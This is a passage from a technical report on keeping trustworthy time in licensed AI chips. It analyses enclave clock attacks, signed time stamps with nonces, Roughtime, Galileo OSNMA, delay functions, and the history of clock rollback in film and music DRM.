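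Triad, the time service by Fernandez and colleagues, checks the processor's time stamp counter by counting how many additions the processor completes in two milliseconds. If the results differ by more than 5 percent, the enclave shuts down. When an interruption makes the time doubtful, the enclave requests the time from two partner enclaves, then from a remote server if neither responds. Fernandez and colleagues also proposed timing access to main memory, with a 10 percent tolerance, in case an attacker changed the processor's frequency, but they left evaluating that check for later. In a test without attacks, the three clocks' average errors were all below a millisecond, though one clock was briefly off by 28 milliseconds.

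Bettinger and colleagues could not obtain the original software, so they wrote their own version from the published description. They confirmed that counting instructions is very precise. In 10,000 runs at a fixed processor frequency, the count averaged about 632,000, with a standard deviation of 2.9, or about 5 ppm, after they removed two outliers. This precision could mislead an AI chip's owner, because the processor's clock and its time stamp counter commonly derive from the same crystal. If they do, they would still agree if somebody slowed that crystal.

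The successful attack targeted calibration, the step in which the enclave estimates how many counts make a second. Triad calibrates by exchanging messages with the remote server, and the attacker can delay those messages. By adding 100 milliseconds to some of the replies, Bettinger and colleagues made an enclave estimate the counter's rate at 3,191 MHz instead of 2,900 MHz. Its clock then lost 91 milliseconds every second, enough to stretch a 30-day license to 33 days. No check raised an alarm, because the attack didn't affect the counter itself, which still ran at a constant rate.

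An attacker could also make a clock run fast. Triad's enclaves adopt a partner's time when it is later than their own, so one fast clock pulled the clocks of honest machines forward. In a licensed cluster, that rule would let one faulty chip make its neighbors' licenses expire early.

*TriHaRd*, by many of the same researchers, repairs these faults. Enclaves measure the counter over a longer period, such as 100 seconds, and check one another's clocks without copying them. They also repeat the check after at most about 1.5 seconds without an interruption, so an attacker can't keep a clock wrong by leaving its enclave uninterrupted. Clocks that weren't attacked stayed within about 0.3 ppm of the correct rate. The largest rate error that escaped detection in the main attack fell from 291 MHz to 0.2 MHz, out of 2,900 MHz. Even that error escaped detection only if the attacked clock kept jumping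 forward to the correct time before its partners checked it, so it was never wrong by more than 130 microseconds. The jumps also made the clock unavailable 40 percent of the time.

The repair needs the remote server and honest operators for most of the machines, and an isolated cluster has neither. But a licensing chip can avoid Triad's weakness, because the manufacturer can measure the chip's clock rates before sale and store them permanently. The chip then doesn't have to measure them over a network that its owner controls.

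Newer processors protect the counter in hardware. According to Bettinger and colleagues, Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, detects when a hypervisor shifts the counter and reports an error. AMD's SEV-SNP has a feature that keeps such changes from affecting other virtual machines. Both would stop the easy software attacks, but neither gives the processor a second, independent clock to check the crystal against.

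### Glitch and frequency detectors

An attacker can also disturb a clock for a fraction of a cycle. A pulse that arrives too early can make a circuit store the wrong value, and a well-timed error might cause the chip to accept an invalid signature or skip a deduction from the meter. Checking the clocks once an hour would miss this, so designers use detectors that examine every pulse.

He, Su and Yang (2025), in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation*, built a clock monitor in an older 65-nanometer process. It sends the clock signal through a chain of delays, adjusts the chain until its total delay matches the width of a normal pulse, and raises an alarm in the same cycle if a later pulse is too short or too long. It works with clocks from 2 MHz to 1.26 GHz. He and colleagues distinguish twelve kinds of glitch. One monitor detects nine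 of them, and a pair detects all twelve. Their tests covered 50 chips and temperatures from −40 to 125 °C.

Each monitor occupies 1,500 square micrometers and draws between 0.2 and 1.12 milliwatts. An AI chip could easily accommodate a hundred pairs, which would take up 0.3 square millimeters, about 0.04 percent of the area of an H100, and use less than a quarter of a watt.

However, the monitor adjusts itself to whatever clock it receives, so it would not detect a signal that was already 10 percent slow when it started. He and colleagues say that an attacker could bypass the monitor only by changing the speed of the logic gates and the width of the clock pulses together, and that this would cause no computing errors. It would still be an attack on a time-limited license, because the chip would calculate correctly while its clock ran slow. A chip could detect this attack by comparing the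 monitor's delay setting with a value stored at the factory. The monitor would then be a rough frequency detector, as sensitive to voltage, temperature and age as a ring oscillator.

In his off-switch design, Petrie suggests putting a glitch detector in each security block and resetting the block's allowance to zero when the detector triggers. With 1,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, a cluster would have 100 million detectors. If each detector gave one false alarm in 1,000 years, the cluster would have about 270 a day, and each false alarm would disable part of a chip until a new license arrived. A test of 50 chips cannot establish an error rate that low. The manufacturer would have to collect data from a large cluster with the resets turned off before letting a single detector reset an allowance.

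## Signed time brought in from outside

Comparing a chip's clocks with one another can expose a slow one, but it cannot supply the date or restore it after a battery fails. The chip has to get the date from a trusted party's message, and the chip's owner decides whether and when that message arrives.

### A time stamp without a nonce

The simplest message is a signed time stamp. The issuer signs the current time and publishes it. The same stamp works for every chip, and nothing has to leave the owner's building. A valid signature proves that it is now no earlier than the stated time *T*. It doesn't show how much later than *T* it is, because the stamp may have been stored for a year before the chip received it.

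The chip can therefore use the stamp only to raise its lower bound on the time. It compares *T* with its own reading and keeps the later one. Suppose a chip without a battery has a license that expires on day 30. It runs until day 10, and its owner plugs it in again on day 85. A stamp from day 84 would end the license at once. A stamp from day 12 would leave the owner 18 days of use, and no stamp would leave 20.

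The owner will naturally supply no stamp, and loses nothing by withholding one, since the chip cannot tell a withheld stamp from a failed delivery. The chip could require a newer stamp after every week of powered-on time, but each stamp would only have to be newer than the last, not current. An owner who had saved every stamp since day 10 could load them in order, each one 75 days late.

### What a nonce adds

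A nonce prevents the owner from using saved timestamps. The chip records its local timer reading *a* as it sends the nonce. The issuer signs the nonce together with the current time *T*, and the chip records its timer reading *b* when the answer arrives.

The issuer must have signed after the chip made the nonce and before the answer arrived. At reading *b*, at most *b* − *a* has therefore passed since the signing, and the true time *t* satisfies

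*T* ≤ *t* ≤ *T* + (*b* − *a*).

The lower limit depends only on the issuer's honesty and clock, but the upper limit also depends on the chip's timer. If the owner can slow that timer by a fraction *e*, the upper limit becomes *T* + (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *e*). If the chip loses power during the exchange, the timer doesn't count the time without power, and there is no upper limit. The chip should therefore keep the nonce in working memory, where a power cut erases it, so the owner has to start again with a new one.

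### A two-day courier trip

Suppose a chip generates a nonce at 9:00 on Monday. A courier takes it to the issuer, who signs it with the current time at 9:00 on Tuesday, and the courier returns to the chip at 9:00 on Wednesday. The chip's timer has advanced by 48 hours since it generated the nonce, so the timer and the signed time together establish only that it is now between 9:00 on Tuesday and 9:00 on Thursday.

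The clock is wrong by the length of the return trip if the chip sets it to *T*, and by the length of the outward trip if the chip uses the later limit. Ordinary network clocks are set to the midpoint, which is exact if both trips take equally long. This works well when the delays are milliseconds and nobody manipulates them. The table compares the three choices, assuming an honest timer.

| How the messages travel | *b* − *a* | Clock set to *T* | Clock set to the midpoint | Clock set to the later limit |
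| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day out, one day back | 2 days | 1 day slow | Correct | 1 day fast |
| One day out, one day back, but the owner keeps the answer for ten days | 12 days | 11 days slow | 5 days slow | 1 day fast |
| Request by email, answer by courier in one day | 1 day | 1 day slow | 12 hours slow | Correct |

Setting the clock to *T* would let the owner extend the license by however long they held back the answer. The later limit is better for licensing because the owner gains nothing by delaying. An honest owner loses only the time the request took to reach the issuer. Emailing the request avoids most of that loss, and the issuer can add a day to each license to make up for slow couriers.

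If a license lasts 30 days from *T*, a chip that uses the later limit will stop when its timer reaches *a* + 30 days, so the license effectively starts when the chip requests it. The chip doesn't need the date to enforce a limit on elapsed time.

A slow timer weakens this result a little. In the second row of the table, a timer that runs 10 percent slow would measure the 12 days as 10.8, and the chip's clock would end up 4.8 hours behind the true time instead of a day ahead. The chip could limit this effect by discarding the nonce after a maximum wait, perhaps a week, and making another.

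### Letting renewals carry the time

Time messages work best when they come with something the owner wants. The license in Petrie's firmware design contains an allowance and two identity numbers but no date. If the issuer added the signing time to every license, an owner who withheld the time would also lose the renewal. Microsoft's PlayReady, a system that protects rented films, similarly lets license servers supply the time.

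Petrie also describes a variant for chips without secure memory that comes close to a full nonce exchange. Each time the chip starts, it generates a usage request containing random data. The owner passes the request to the regulator, whose signed reply authorizes a set number of operations. Adding *T* to that reply would set the chip's clock, including a battery-backed clock that had stopped, without extra courier trips. If the chip accepts only one open request at a time, the owner can't stockpile licenses.

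When the issuer refuses renewals, as it would in an emergency stop, the chip no longer gets the time from them. The owner then has no reason to bring in any more messages, so the chip depends on its own clock until its last license expires. With a reliable battery-backed clock and 30-day licenses, that happens within 30 days. Without a battery, the clock doesn't count time while the power is off, so the license could last for years unless the chip discards it at power-off.

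### RFC 3161, Network Time Security and Roughtime

The internet already has several standard formats for trustworthy time. They differ in whether a courier can carry their messages.

RFC 3161, a standard from 2001, defines how a time-stamping authority signs a document's digest together with the time. A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters the document. Companies use these stamps to prove that a contract or a program existed before a certain date. If the document is instead a nonce made by a licensed chip, the signature proves that the authority's time *T* came after the chip made the nonce. The authority needs no special software and does not have to know what it is signing. The chip's owner can send the request by email or courier.

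Checking the authority's identity is harder. Timestamps normally come with a certificate that has its own expiry date, and a chip that has lost the time cannot check that date. The manufacturer could avoid this problem by storing the authority's public key in the chip.

Network Time Security (NTS), a standard since 2020, protects the Network Time Protocol, which most computers use to set their clocks. The computer and the server first agree on secret keys over an encrypted connection, then use those keys to authenticate the time messages. This takes several rounds of messages, and if a courier carried them, the server would time out long before the courier returned. The server's replies also have no public signature that a third party could check later. NTS therefore suits the issuer's own computers, which need the correct time to write it into licenses, but not an isolated chip.

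NTS also has a starting problem, because a computer needs the approximate date to check an NTS server's certificate. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) supplies that date to a device that starts without the time and holds only a list of servers and their public keys. The device sends a 32-byte nonce, and the server returns a signed time and a radius, its estimate of its own error in seconds. With radius *R*, the chip's limits become *T* − *R* and *T* + *R* + (*b* − *a*). A radius of a few seconds adds little uncertainty when the courier takes two days.

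Ladd and Dansarie also give a formula for how the uncertainty grows after the exchange. If the local clock's rate can be wrong by at most a fraction *φ*, each limit moves outward by *φd* after *d* seconds.

The protocol was designed for connected devices, but each exchange takes only one request and one answer, so a courier could carry both. A device should use at least three servers, run by different parties. It makes the first nonce at random and derives each later nonce from the previous server's answer plus fresh random data, which proves the order of the answers. The device then queries the same servers a second time, because a server that gives too early a time may go unnoticed in the first round. If server A falsely answers "February" and server B then correctly answers "March", both answers could be true. If A answers "February" again after B's "March", the answers contradict each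 other, and the signed answers prove to anyone that at least one server was wrong.

An isolated chip would give the courier the first nonce. The courier's laptop could then run the whole sequence in a few seconds, and the chip would check the complete chain of answers when the courier returned. The chip's designer would have to raise the maximum permitted delay, which Roughtime does not specify, from seconds to days. Several governments that did not trust one another could each run a server, so that no single government could help its own companies by signing false dates.

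Roughtime servers sign with temporary keys, each valid for a stated period, so that the long-term key can stay offline. Ladd and Dansarie warn that a temporary key remains dangerous after its period ends. A chip owner who stole last January's key could answer a fresh nonce with a date in January. A clock that moves only forward would reject that date, but a chip that had lost its saved time might not. Ladd and Dansarie again recommend asking several servers.

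A Roughtime server can also answer requests from a large cluster with a single signature. It hashes each request, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. Each chip receives the hashes it needs to confirm that its own request is included in the signed hash. For 100,000 chips, that is 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, per chip.

The owner's host computer could combine the nonces in the same way, so the courier would carry out a single 32-byte hash instead of 3.2 megabytes of nonces. Any of the chips could check the result without trusting the host. This would also ease owners' worries about leaks, since 32 bytes can't hide much data. Either an RFC 3161 authority or a Roughtime server could sign the hash.

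| Protocol | What it contributes | Can a courier carry it? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFC 3161 | Signed time for any hash, including one made from nonces | Yes | Standard since 2001, in wide use |
| Network Time Security | Accurate, authenticated time for connected computers | No | Standard since 2020 |
| Roughtime | Signed time from several servers, with proof if one is wrong | Yes, with a longer permitted delay | Approved as experimental in 2026 |

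The IESG, which steers the body that sets internet standards, approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental document. In spring 2026, version 19 was in the editors' queue. Ladd and Dansarie say the protocol still needs operating experience, particularly with maintaining lists of trusted servers and judging reports of misbehavior. They also note that a quantum computer could break its only signature method, which is a concern for a key that must stay in a chip for years.

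### Authenticated time from Galileo

A radio signal would spare the owner the courier. Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time continuously, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate an ordinary civilian signal. Europe's Galileo system therefore added Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It uses a method called TESLA, in which the sender discloses each secret key after using it:

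1. A satellite broadcasts navigation data and a tag, a short code that the system computes from the data with a secret key.
2. The satellites broadcast the key at least 30 seconds later.
3. The receiver hashes the key repeatedly until it reaches an earlier key that it already trusts. The first key in this chain carries a digital signature from Galileo's operator.
4. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares it with the one it received.

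Once a key is public, anyone can make valid tags for false data. The receiver must therefore confirm that the data and tag arrived before the key was released, which requires its own roughly correct clock.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) set the limit at 30 seconds, or 330 seconds for special tags whose keys are released five minutes later. A receiver that meets neither limit must not use OSNMA. The magazine *Inside GNSS* (2026) reports that Galileo's service center has since updated its receiver guidance, so these figures describe the January 2024 edition.

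To avoid false alarms, the receiver's clock must be accurate to within half the limit, which is 15 seconds, or 165 seconds for the slower tags. A battery-backed clock that drifts by 20 ppm would stay within 15 seconds for almost nine days and within 165 seconds for about three months, so a chip could still use the slower tags after three months in storage. The courier exchange described earlier leaves the time uncertain by up to two days, which is far too much to start OSNMA.

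OSNMA also needs occasional contact with the ground. The receiver must download new root data when Galileo replaces it, typically after more than ten years, and connect to a server if the satellites broadcast an alert message. A courier could deliver the root data, but an isolated chip could not use OSNMA after an alert until somebody dealt with it.

Galileo's OSNMA service became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025, and manufacturers have built it into timing receivers and a chip for small connected devices. The center also notes that OSNMA lets a receiver identify data that did not come from Galileo but does not prevent spoofing or jamming.

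### A delayed signal still has valid keys

An owner who wants an old date can record the satellites' signals and play them back ten days later. The recording contains genuine data, tags and keys in the right order and with the right spacing, so it passes every check in the four steps, and only the receiver's own clock can reveal the delay.

*Independent Time Synchronization for Resilient GNSS Receivers* (Fernandez-Hernandez, Walter et al., 2020) traces this problem to the lack of a return channel. In the original TESLA method, the receiver sends a random value (a nonce) to a server, which returns it in a signed time message. A receiver cannot send anything to a navigation satellite. Digitally signing every satellite message wouldn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can replay signed messages too.

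Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues give a condition for starting up safely. If the receiver's clock reads *t*(ref) with an error of at most *B*, and the signal gives the time as *t*(sig), then the receiver may proceed only if

*t*(ref) − *t*(sig) < *T*(L) − *B*,

where *T*(L) is the 30- or 330-second limit. With a 30-second limit and a clock accurate to 10 seconds, the receiver rejects any signal more than 20 seconds behind its clock.

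The owner might instead begin with the live signal and increase the delay a little each day. If the receiver always corrects its clock from the signal, the clock falls further and further behind. The European Union's guidelines warn about this risk because the time a receiver computes from authenticated data "is not itself authenticated". The chip could limit each correction to the amount its clock would normally drift, so that the owner gained less than a minute a month. But then the satellites would add little to the clock's own guarantee, and they could not restore the date after the battery dies.

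Other work on satellite receivers also relies on an independent clock. Spanghero and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Time-based GNSS attack detection*, compare satellite time with several trusted sources, including clocks on the device and secure time servers on a network, and report that they can detect even finely controlled attacks. Of these sources, an isolated chip would have only its own clock. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) considers aircraft, which may lack steady access to a time server and would depend on low-drift clocks between maintenance sessions. A chip between courier visits is in a similar position, but its holder may not share an airline's interest in keeping accurate time. Even for aircraft, an adversary can delay the synchronization messages.

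A chip without a clock can still use Galileo's broadcasts to set a lower bound on the current time. Nobody outside Galileo's operator should have a key before the satellites release it, and each key's place in the chain corresponds to a particular 30-second period. A chip that receives a valid key for noon on 1 March can therefore conclude that the time is noon that day or later, even if somebody has forged all the data around the key. A signed stamp without a nonce provides the same lower bound, and the owner can withhold the Galileo key just as easily by unplugging the antenna.

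A second Galileo service will authenticate the ranging signal itself, which receivers use to measure their distance to the satellites. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that internal testing began in December 2025 and that the encrypted signal should cover nearly the whole constellation by the end of 2026. Users will need files from the internet, so someone would have to deliver them regularly to an isolated chip. The service would make signals harder to forge, but a chip's owner could presumably still record and delay them.

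### Antennas and the Iridium alternative

Galileo's satellites orbit about 23,000 kilometers up, and their signals are usually too weak to use in the middle of a data center. The owner would have to put an antenna on the roof and run a cable to the chips, and that cable is a convenient place to insert a recorder. The chips would not need their own radios if one receiver passed the data, tags and keys to the whole cluster and each chip checked the codes itself.

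Satellite Time and Location (STL) is a signal broadcast by the Iridium communication satellites, which orbit at about 780 kilometers. It is roughly a thousand times stronger on the ground than signals from navigation satellites, so receivers can often pick it up indoors, though metal walls and racks may still block it. In 2024, Iridium bought the company that developed STL, and it sells access to the signal.

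O'Gara and colleagues consider both STL and OSNMA for verifying where chips are, rather than for licensing. They expect that owners or users would probably have to set up antennas and that the scheme's operators would pay for access to the satellite services. They also note that defending against replayed signals may require a secure clock near the chip. STL has the same weakness as Galileo because it is also a one-way broadcast. Its better indoor reception would make installation easier for honest owners but would not stop a dishonest one from delaying the signal.

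For licensing, a satellite receiver seems a poor substitute for the nonce exchange. It costs more, needs a good clock before it can start, and leaves the owner in control of the antenna. It might be worthwhile if the issuer also wanted to verify the chips' location.

### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes a new random number at fixed intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that releases a signed 512-bit value every minute. Several organizations jointly run another, called drand, and no single member can compute a value ahead of time. A chip that receives a valid value for a given minute has proof that the current time is no earlier than that minute.

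By itself, a beacon value adds little to an ordinary signed stamp, and the owner can withhold both. But it can stop an issuer from setting the clock ahead by mistake. If the issuer's staff accidentally sign a stamp for 2036, a chip that also requires a matching beacon value will reject it, because that value does not exist yet. With a shared beacon such as drand, even an issuer trying to disable chips with a false date would need help from enough of the beacon's members. A beacon could therefore serve as the second signer for large forward jumps of the clock.

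### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function takes a long time to compute but only a moment to check. The usual example is repeated squaring. Starting from a number *x*, the computer squares it *n* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N* each time:

*y* = *x*^(2^*n*) mod *N*.

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so buying more computers does not speed up the work, provided nobody knows the prime factors of *N*. A short proof lets a chip confirm that *y* is correct without repeating the calculation.

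If the chip chose *x* at random and the fastest hardware in the world could do 10 million squarings a second, a correct answer with *n* = 2.6 × 10^13 would prove that at least 30 days had passed. But someone with a machine ten times faster would finish in three days, and the chip would wrongly count 30.

The larger problem is that a delay function can only prove that at least 30 days have passed, while a licensed chip needs evidence that no more than 30 days have. Supplying the answer would end the owner's license, so the owner has a reason to withhold it. Requiring the answer before the chip runs wouldn't help, because the owner could do the calculation in 30 days and present the result after a year. If the chip did the squaring itself, the calculation would be another clock that stops when the power goes off.

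Delay functions could work where the owner benefits from showing that time has passed. For example, after a failed clock check, a chip without a reliable clock could lock itself for at least a day and unlock when the owner presented a day's worth of squarings.

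## How rental films and music enforced expiry dates

For AI chips, most of these clocks and signed messages exist only as proposals. Film and music companies have had to enforce expiry dates on offline devices since the early 2000s, because customers wanted to play rented files on laptops, phones and portable players. They use digital rights management (DRM), software that encrypts a file and puts the decryption key in a license, which sets the conditions under which the player may use the key. As with a licensed chip, the person holding the device can gain by tampering with its clock.

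### Windows Media DRM

Windows Media DRM, Microsoft's system in the 2000s, let sellers limit when and for how long a customer could play a file. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* lists a fixed expiry date, a number of hours after the customer first plays the file, and a number of hours after the computer first stores the license. For example, a seller might allow 24 hours from first play, or 72 hours from when the license was stored. Sellers could also set a begin date, before which the file would not play. On a PC, these limits depended on a clock that the customer could change in the system settings.

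Two optional settings, both off by default, dealt with clock rollback. One deleted the license if the customer set the clock back, and the other disabled it until the clock was correct again. If a seller set an expiry date but turned on neither setting, the customer could presumably use the expired license again by setting the clock back.

Disabling the license seems better than deleting it, because an honest customer whose clock has run fast also has to set it back, and would lose the rental if the license were deleted. Disabling still stops a cheater from using the license while the clock is wrong, and an honest customer gets it back once the clock is right.

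Another setting, the grace period, applied when a player lost the time altogether, for instance because its battery ran flat. The player made a "best guess" at the current time from the last secure time it knew, and kept playing content until the grace period ended. The default was zero hours, so content stopped playing until the player had the time again.

The player's best guess at the time is a lower bound, and the grace period limits how long the player relies on it. An AI chip could do the same after its clock battery failed. A 24-hour grace period would let an isolated cluster keep working while a courier took up to a day to fetch a signed time. But a dishonest owner could also get 24 hours out of each stored chip long after its license should have expired. The chip would have to save how many hours of the grace period it had used and allow only one grace period per signed time message.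 Otherwise the owner could start another grace period by disconnecting the battery again.

### PlayReady's two clocks

Microsoft's later system, PlayReady, has stricter clock requirements. Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* describes two types of clock that device makers can choose between. A Secure Clock is a hardware real-time clock that resists unauthorized access and must get its time from a secure clock service. Microsoft runs several versions of this service for devices with different PlayReady versions and security levels. An Anti-rollback Clock can take its time from any source, and the player only has to verify periodically that the clock has advanced.

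A device with neither clock can still play protected films, but it may not handle any license with a time limit. Microsoft's *License and Policies* also requires that the trusted clock be set and that a player be able to interpret an expiry rule before using the license.

The Anti-rollback Clock has to move forward, but its definition doesn't require it to keep pace with real time. Film services commonly give customers 30 days to start a downloaded rental and 48 hours to finish it. Suppose a customer watches for two hours on a Friday evening, and the player last records the time as 10:00 p.m. A week later, the customer sets the clock back to 10:01 p.m. on that first Friday. The clock passes the check because it reads one minute later than the last recorded time. By repeating this every week, the customer could spread the 48 hours over 24 evenings, which would take more than five months. Microsoft's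 software may check more than the definition requires, and a player that went online could get the correct time.

The customer in this example still gets only 48 hours of viewing, because the clock in effect measures powered-on time. A film studio can accept this, since few people want to watch a film 24 times. But an issuer that wants every AI chip to stop by a certain date needs something closer to the Secure Clock, because switching a chip off would otherwise postpone its expiry.

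Since PlayReady version 4.5, a player whose clock has no time set can contact the license server, which can include the time in its response. This is a commercial version of sending the time with license renewals. The server needs a special certificate from Microsoft, so not every company that can issue licenses can also set clocks. The server can also send the time without a license. An issuer of AI chip licenses could do this to help an owner whose chip's clock battery failed before the license expired, without granting any additional use.

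Microsoft also had to handle devices that gained trusted time through an update. A player may still hold time-limited licenses from before the update, so the license server has to be ready to replace them. An issuer that added trusted time to AI chips already in use would face the same problem. The update should cancel the old licenses and require new ones, because the chip accepted the old ones using an untrusted clock.

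### Restoring an old license store

PlayReady keeps its licenses in a data store on the device. A customer can copy the store, set the clock back and restore the copy, so that the player finds no record of a later time. In an example from Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies*, a customer gets a license on 1 August 2018 for one film, valid until 30 August, and a license on 1 September for a second film, valid until 30 September. The customer then copies the data store. The table shows which films would play if the customer later restored the copy and set the clock to different dates.

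| Clock set to | Licenses with end dates only | Licenses with begin and end dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 August | Both films | First film |
| 1 September | Second film | Second film |
| 1 October | Neither | Neither |

Without begin dates, a clock set to 1 August opens every license the customer has acquired since, because none of them has reached its end date. With begin dates, a false date opens only the licenses that were valid on that date. (Microsoft's own text sets the clock to a date before 1 August and says that the first film will play, but strictly neither license would be valid then.)

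Begin dates don't stop a customer from replaying any one license forever. Microsoft says that a customer can still get around begin dates by making more copies of the data store, but that the copies become harder to manage as the number of films grows, making the attack "far less feasible" for a large collection.

Begin dates would do much less to protect AI chip licenses. A film fan wants to open a whole library, but a chip's owner needs only one valid license, so a single saved copy would be enough to keep the chip running. A begin date therefore can't replace a monotonic counter.

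Begin dates are more useful for licenses that contain both dates and a usage budget. They prevent an owner who already holds next month's license from adding its budget to this month's. But they also give the owner a reason to set the clock forward to make the next license valid early. A clock that moves only forward would allow this jump, so the chip should accept large jumps only from signed time messages.

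### Checking the clock at renewal

A begin date can also lock out an honest customer whose clock is a few minutes slow. For older players, Microsoft recommends setting the begin date slightly in the past. In its example, the server's clock reads 8:00 p.m. and the phone's reads 7:56. The server sets the begin date to 7:55, so the film starts at once.

Players from version 3 onward send their own clock reading with the license request. In Microsoft's example, if the player's clock is within an hour of the server's, the server uses the player's time as the license's begin date. If the difference is larger, the server refuses the license and asks the customer to correct the clock.

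An AI chip could include a signed clock reading in its renewal request in the same way. If the chip were connected and the issuer tolerated an hour of error, the issuer would notice a clock that had lost more than an hour in 30 days, a slowdown of about 0.14 percent. The check is much less sensitive for an isolated chip because the request takes time to arrive. If the issuer had to allow a day for the courier, an owner could email the request instead and hide a clock that ran up to 3.3 percent slow. Like time messages carried by renewals, the check ends when the issuer refuses to renew.

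Another PlayReady feature could reduce the number of files a courier has to carry. A subscriber to a music service might have thousands of songs, each with its own license. Microsoft advises services to leave time limits out of these "leaf" licenses and put them in a single "root" license, which the service renews, say, monthly. A song plays only if both licenses are valid. The issuer of AI chip licenses could give each chip a permanent leaf license and renew one root license a month for the whole cluster, so the courier would carry one file instead of 100,000. But to refuse renewal to a single chip, the issuer would have to give all the others a new root license that excluded it.

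### DRM Time on mobile phones

Phone makers developed their own standard through the Open Mobile Alliance (OMA), an industry group founded in 2002. More than 50 handsets supported the first version of OMA's DRM by 2004, according to Cover Pages, a site that documents data standards. The second version allowed more kinds of limits. *DRM time setting method and apparatus of portable terminal* (Kang, Han and Lee, 2010), a Samsung patent application, lists limits on the number of plays, the dates of use, the interval of use and accumulated time, among others. A draft of the second version, quoted by Cover Pages, required a phone to refuse permission if it couldn't interpret or enforce a limit. A licensing chip needs the same rule, because otherwise an owner could escape a new kind of limit by keeping old firmware.

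Phones checked dates against a separate clock, which the industry called DRM Time. Another patent application, on USPTO.report, describes it as a secure time source that the user cannot change. The application also explains that mobile television subscribers might receive two licenses at once, one for the current month and one for the next, which would give them a small reserve.

Setting DRM Time was harder than protecting it. Mobile networks could send phones the time, but *Wireless device having a secure clock authentication method and apparatus* points out that operators didn't have to and that coverage was sporadic. A phone could instead get the time from an internet server, but customers would have to pay for the connection and might dislike a phone that contacted a server by itself. A server failure also must not disable millions of phones.

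Kang and colleagues proposed taking the time from sources a phone already had. When a phone downloads a file, the web server's response usually includes the date and time in its header. The phone could also get the time from nearby devices, such as a laptop or printer, and average the results if there were several. This was practical for phones that did not support a more secure method. It would be useless against a hostile chip owner, because ordinary web headers are unsigned and the owner would control every nearby device.

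### Licenses that have to remember

Some licenses change as the customer uses them. If a license allows ten plays, the player has to record how many are left. *Enabling Fairer Digital Rights Management with Trusted Computing* (Sadeghi, Wolf and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to keep such records on an ordinary PC, where the owner could copy the whole hard disk and later restore it to get back used plays. The paper notes that public documentation from Microsoft and Apple did not mention how their systems resisted this attack.

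Their prototype ran a small security kernel underneath Linux. It kept an encrypted index of all licenses on the hard disk and used a monotonic counter in the PC's TPM to detect an old copy of the index. Reinstalling the system destroyed the keys, so old licenses became unusable instead of starting over.

One TPM specification required a counter to withstand one increment every five seconds for at least seven years, or about 44 million increments. That is at least 30 times the endurance that *Trust Management as a Service* reports for TPM counters. A chip designer should therefore test the actual part before relying on either figure.

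A counter can enforce a license that allows ten plays, but not a timed loan. Sadeghi and colleagues give the example of a customer who lends a friend a song for a week, during which the customer's own copy must stay disabled. They say this "assumes the availability of secure time", which their design does not provide.

Lending also gives the lender a reason to make a clock run fast. A lender who set the clock a week ahead could use the song while the friend still had it. If an issuer let owners lend an allowance from one AI chip to another, the issuer could no longer assume that owners gain only from slow clocks.

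### Evidence of real rollbacks

There is little public evidence that customers set their clocks back to extend real rentals. Microsoft describes the attack to explain begin dates but gives no figures on how often it happened. Sadeghi and colleagues say that attackers had defeated existing systems in various ways, but they don't describe anyone replaying a rented film with a false date.

The lack of reported cases doesn't mean that the clocks were strong, because a customer who wanted to keep a film could often find an unprotected copy online, which was easier than managing backups and false dates. Anyone who succeeded at home would also have had little reason to report it.

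### The PlayStation 3 leap-year fault

Clock faults that affected honest customers are much better documented. On 1 March 2010, older models of Sony's PlayStation 3 game console malfunctioned worldwide. According to PlayStation Blog's *PSN Error Update* (2010), the date could change to 1 January 2000, customers could not sign in to Sony's network, and some games would not start. Customers also could not watch certain rented videos that had not yet expired. Sony advised owners of the affected models not to use them until it had fixed the problem.

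Alexander (2010) reported that the fault also blocked offline games that had to synchronize trophies, the awards players earn for achievements. The Independent put sales of the PlayStation 3 before the newer slim model at 35 million or more. ABC7's *PlayStation 3 Network plagued by bug* (2010) noted that Sony would not say how many customers were affected.

Sony found that the consoles had treated 2010 as a leap year. The problem disappeared when their internal date moved from 29 February to 1 March, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Sony gives the all-clear over PS3 clock bug*. The Independent's *PlayStation 3 restored to normal service after day of crisis* compared it to a calendar fault in Microsoft's Zune music player on 31 December 2008. The article expected Sony to release an update to prevent the fault from returning in 2014.

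Sony did not explain in its statement why the consoles made this mistake, but a plausible reason is the way clock chips store dates. Many use four bits for each decimal digit, so the year "10" has the same bits as the binary number 16. Software that read the year as ordinary binary would add a leap day, because 16 is divisible by four. It would also read "14" as 20, another multiple of four, which fits the expected repeat in 2014.

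Unlike a dead battery, a calendar error disables every device of the same design on the same day. In an AI cluster, a day-long failure of this kind could stop a training run on 100,000 chips, and spare chips of the same model would fail too. A licensing chip can avoid this type of error by counting seconds from a fixed date and comparing the total with an expiry that the issuer also writes in seconds, so the chip doesn't have to calculate months or leap years.

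### Dead batteries in the PlayStation 4

The PlayStation 4's problem developed more slowly, starting when its clock battery died. Slashdot's *The Looming Software Kill-Switch Lurking In Aging PlayStation Hardware*, quoting Ars Technica, explained that losing the battery set a firmware flag indicating that the clock might be wrong. The console then had to contact Sony's servers. Without a connection, it could not run any games, even from a disc, according to VGC's *PS4’s latest system update reportedly stops it losing functionality*. VGC calculated that more than 115 million consoles would eventually stop playing games if Sony closed its network.

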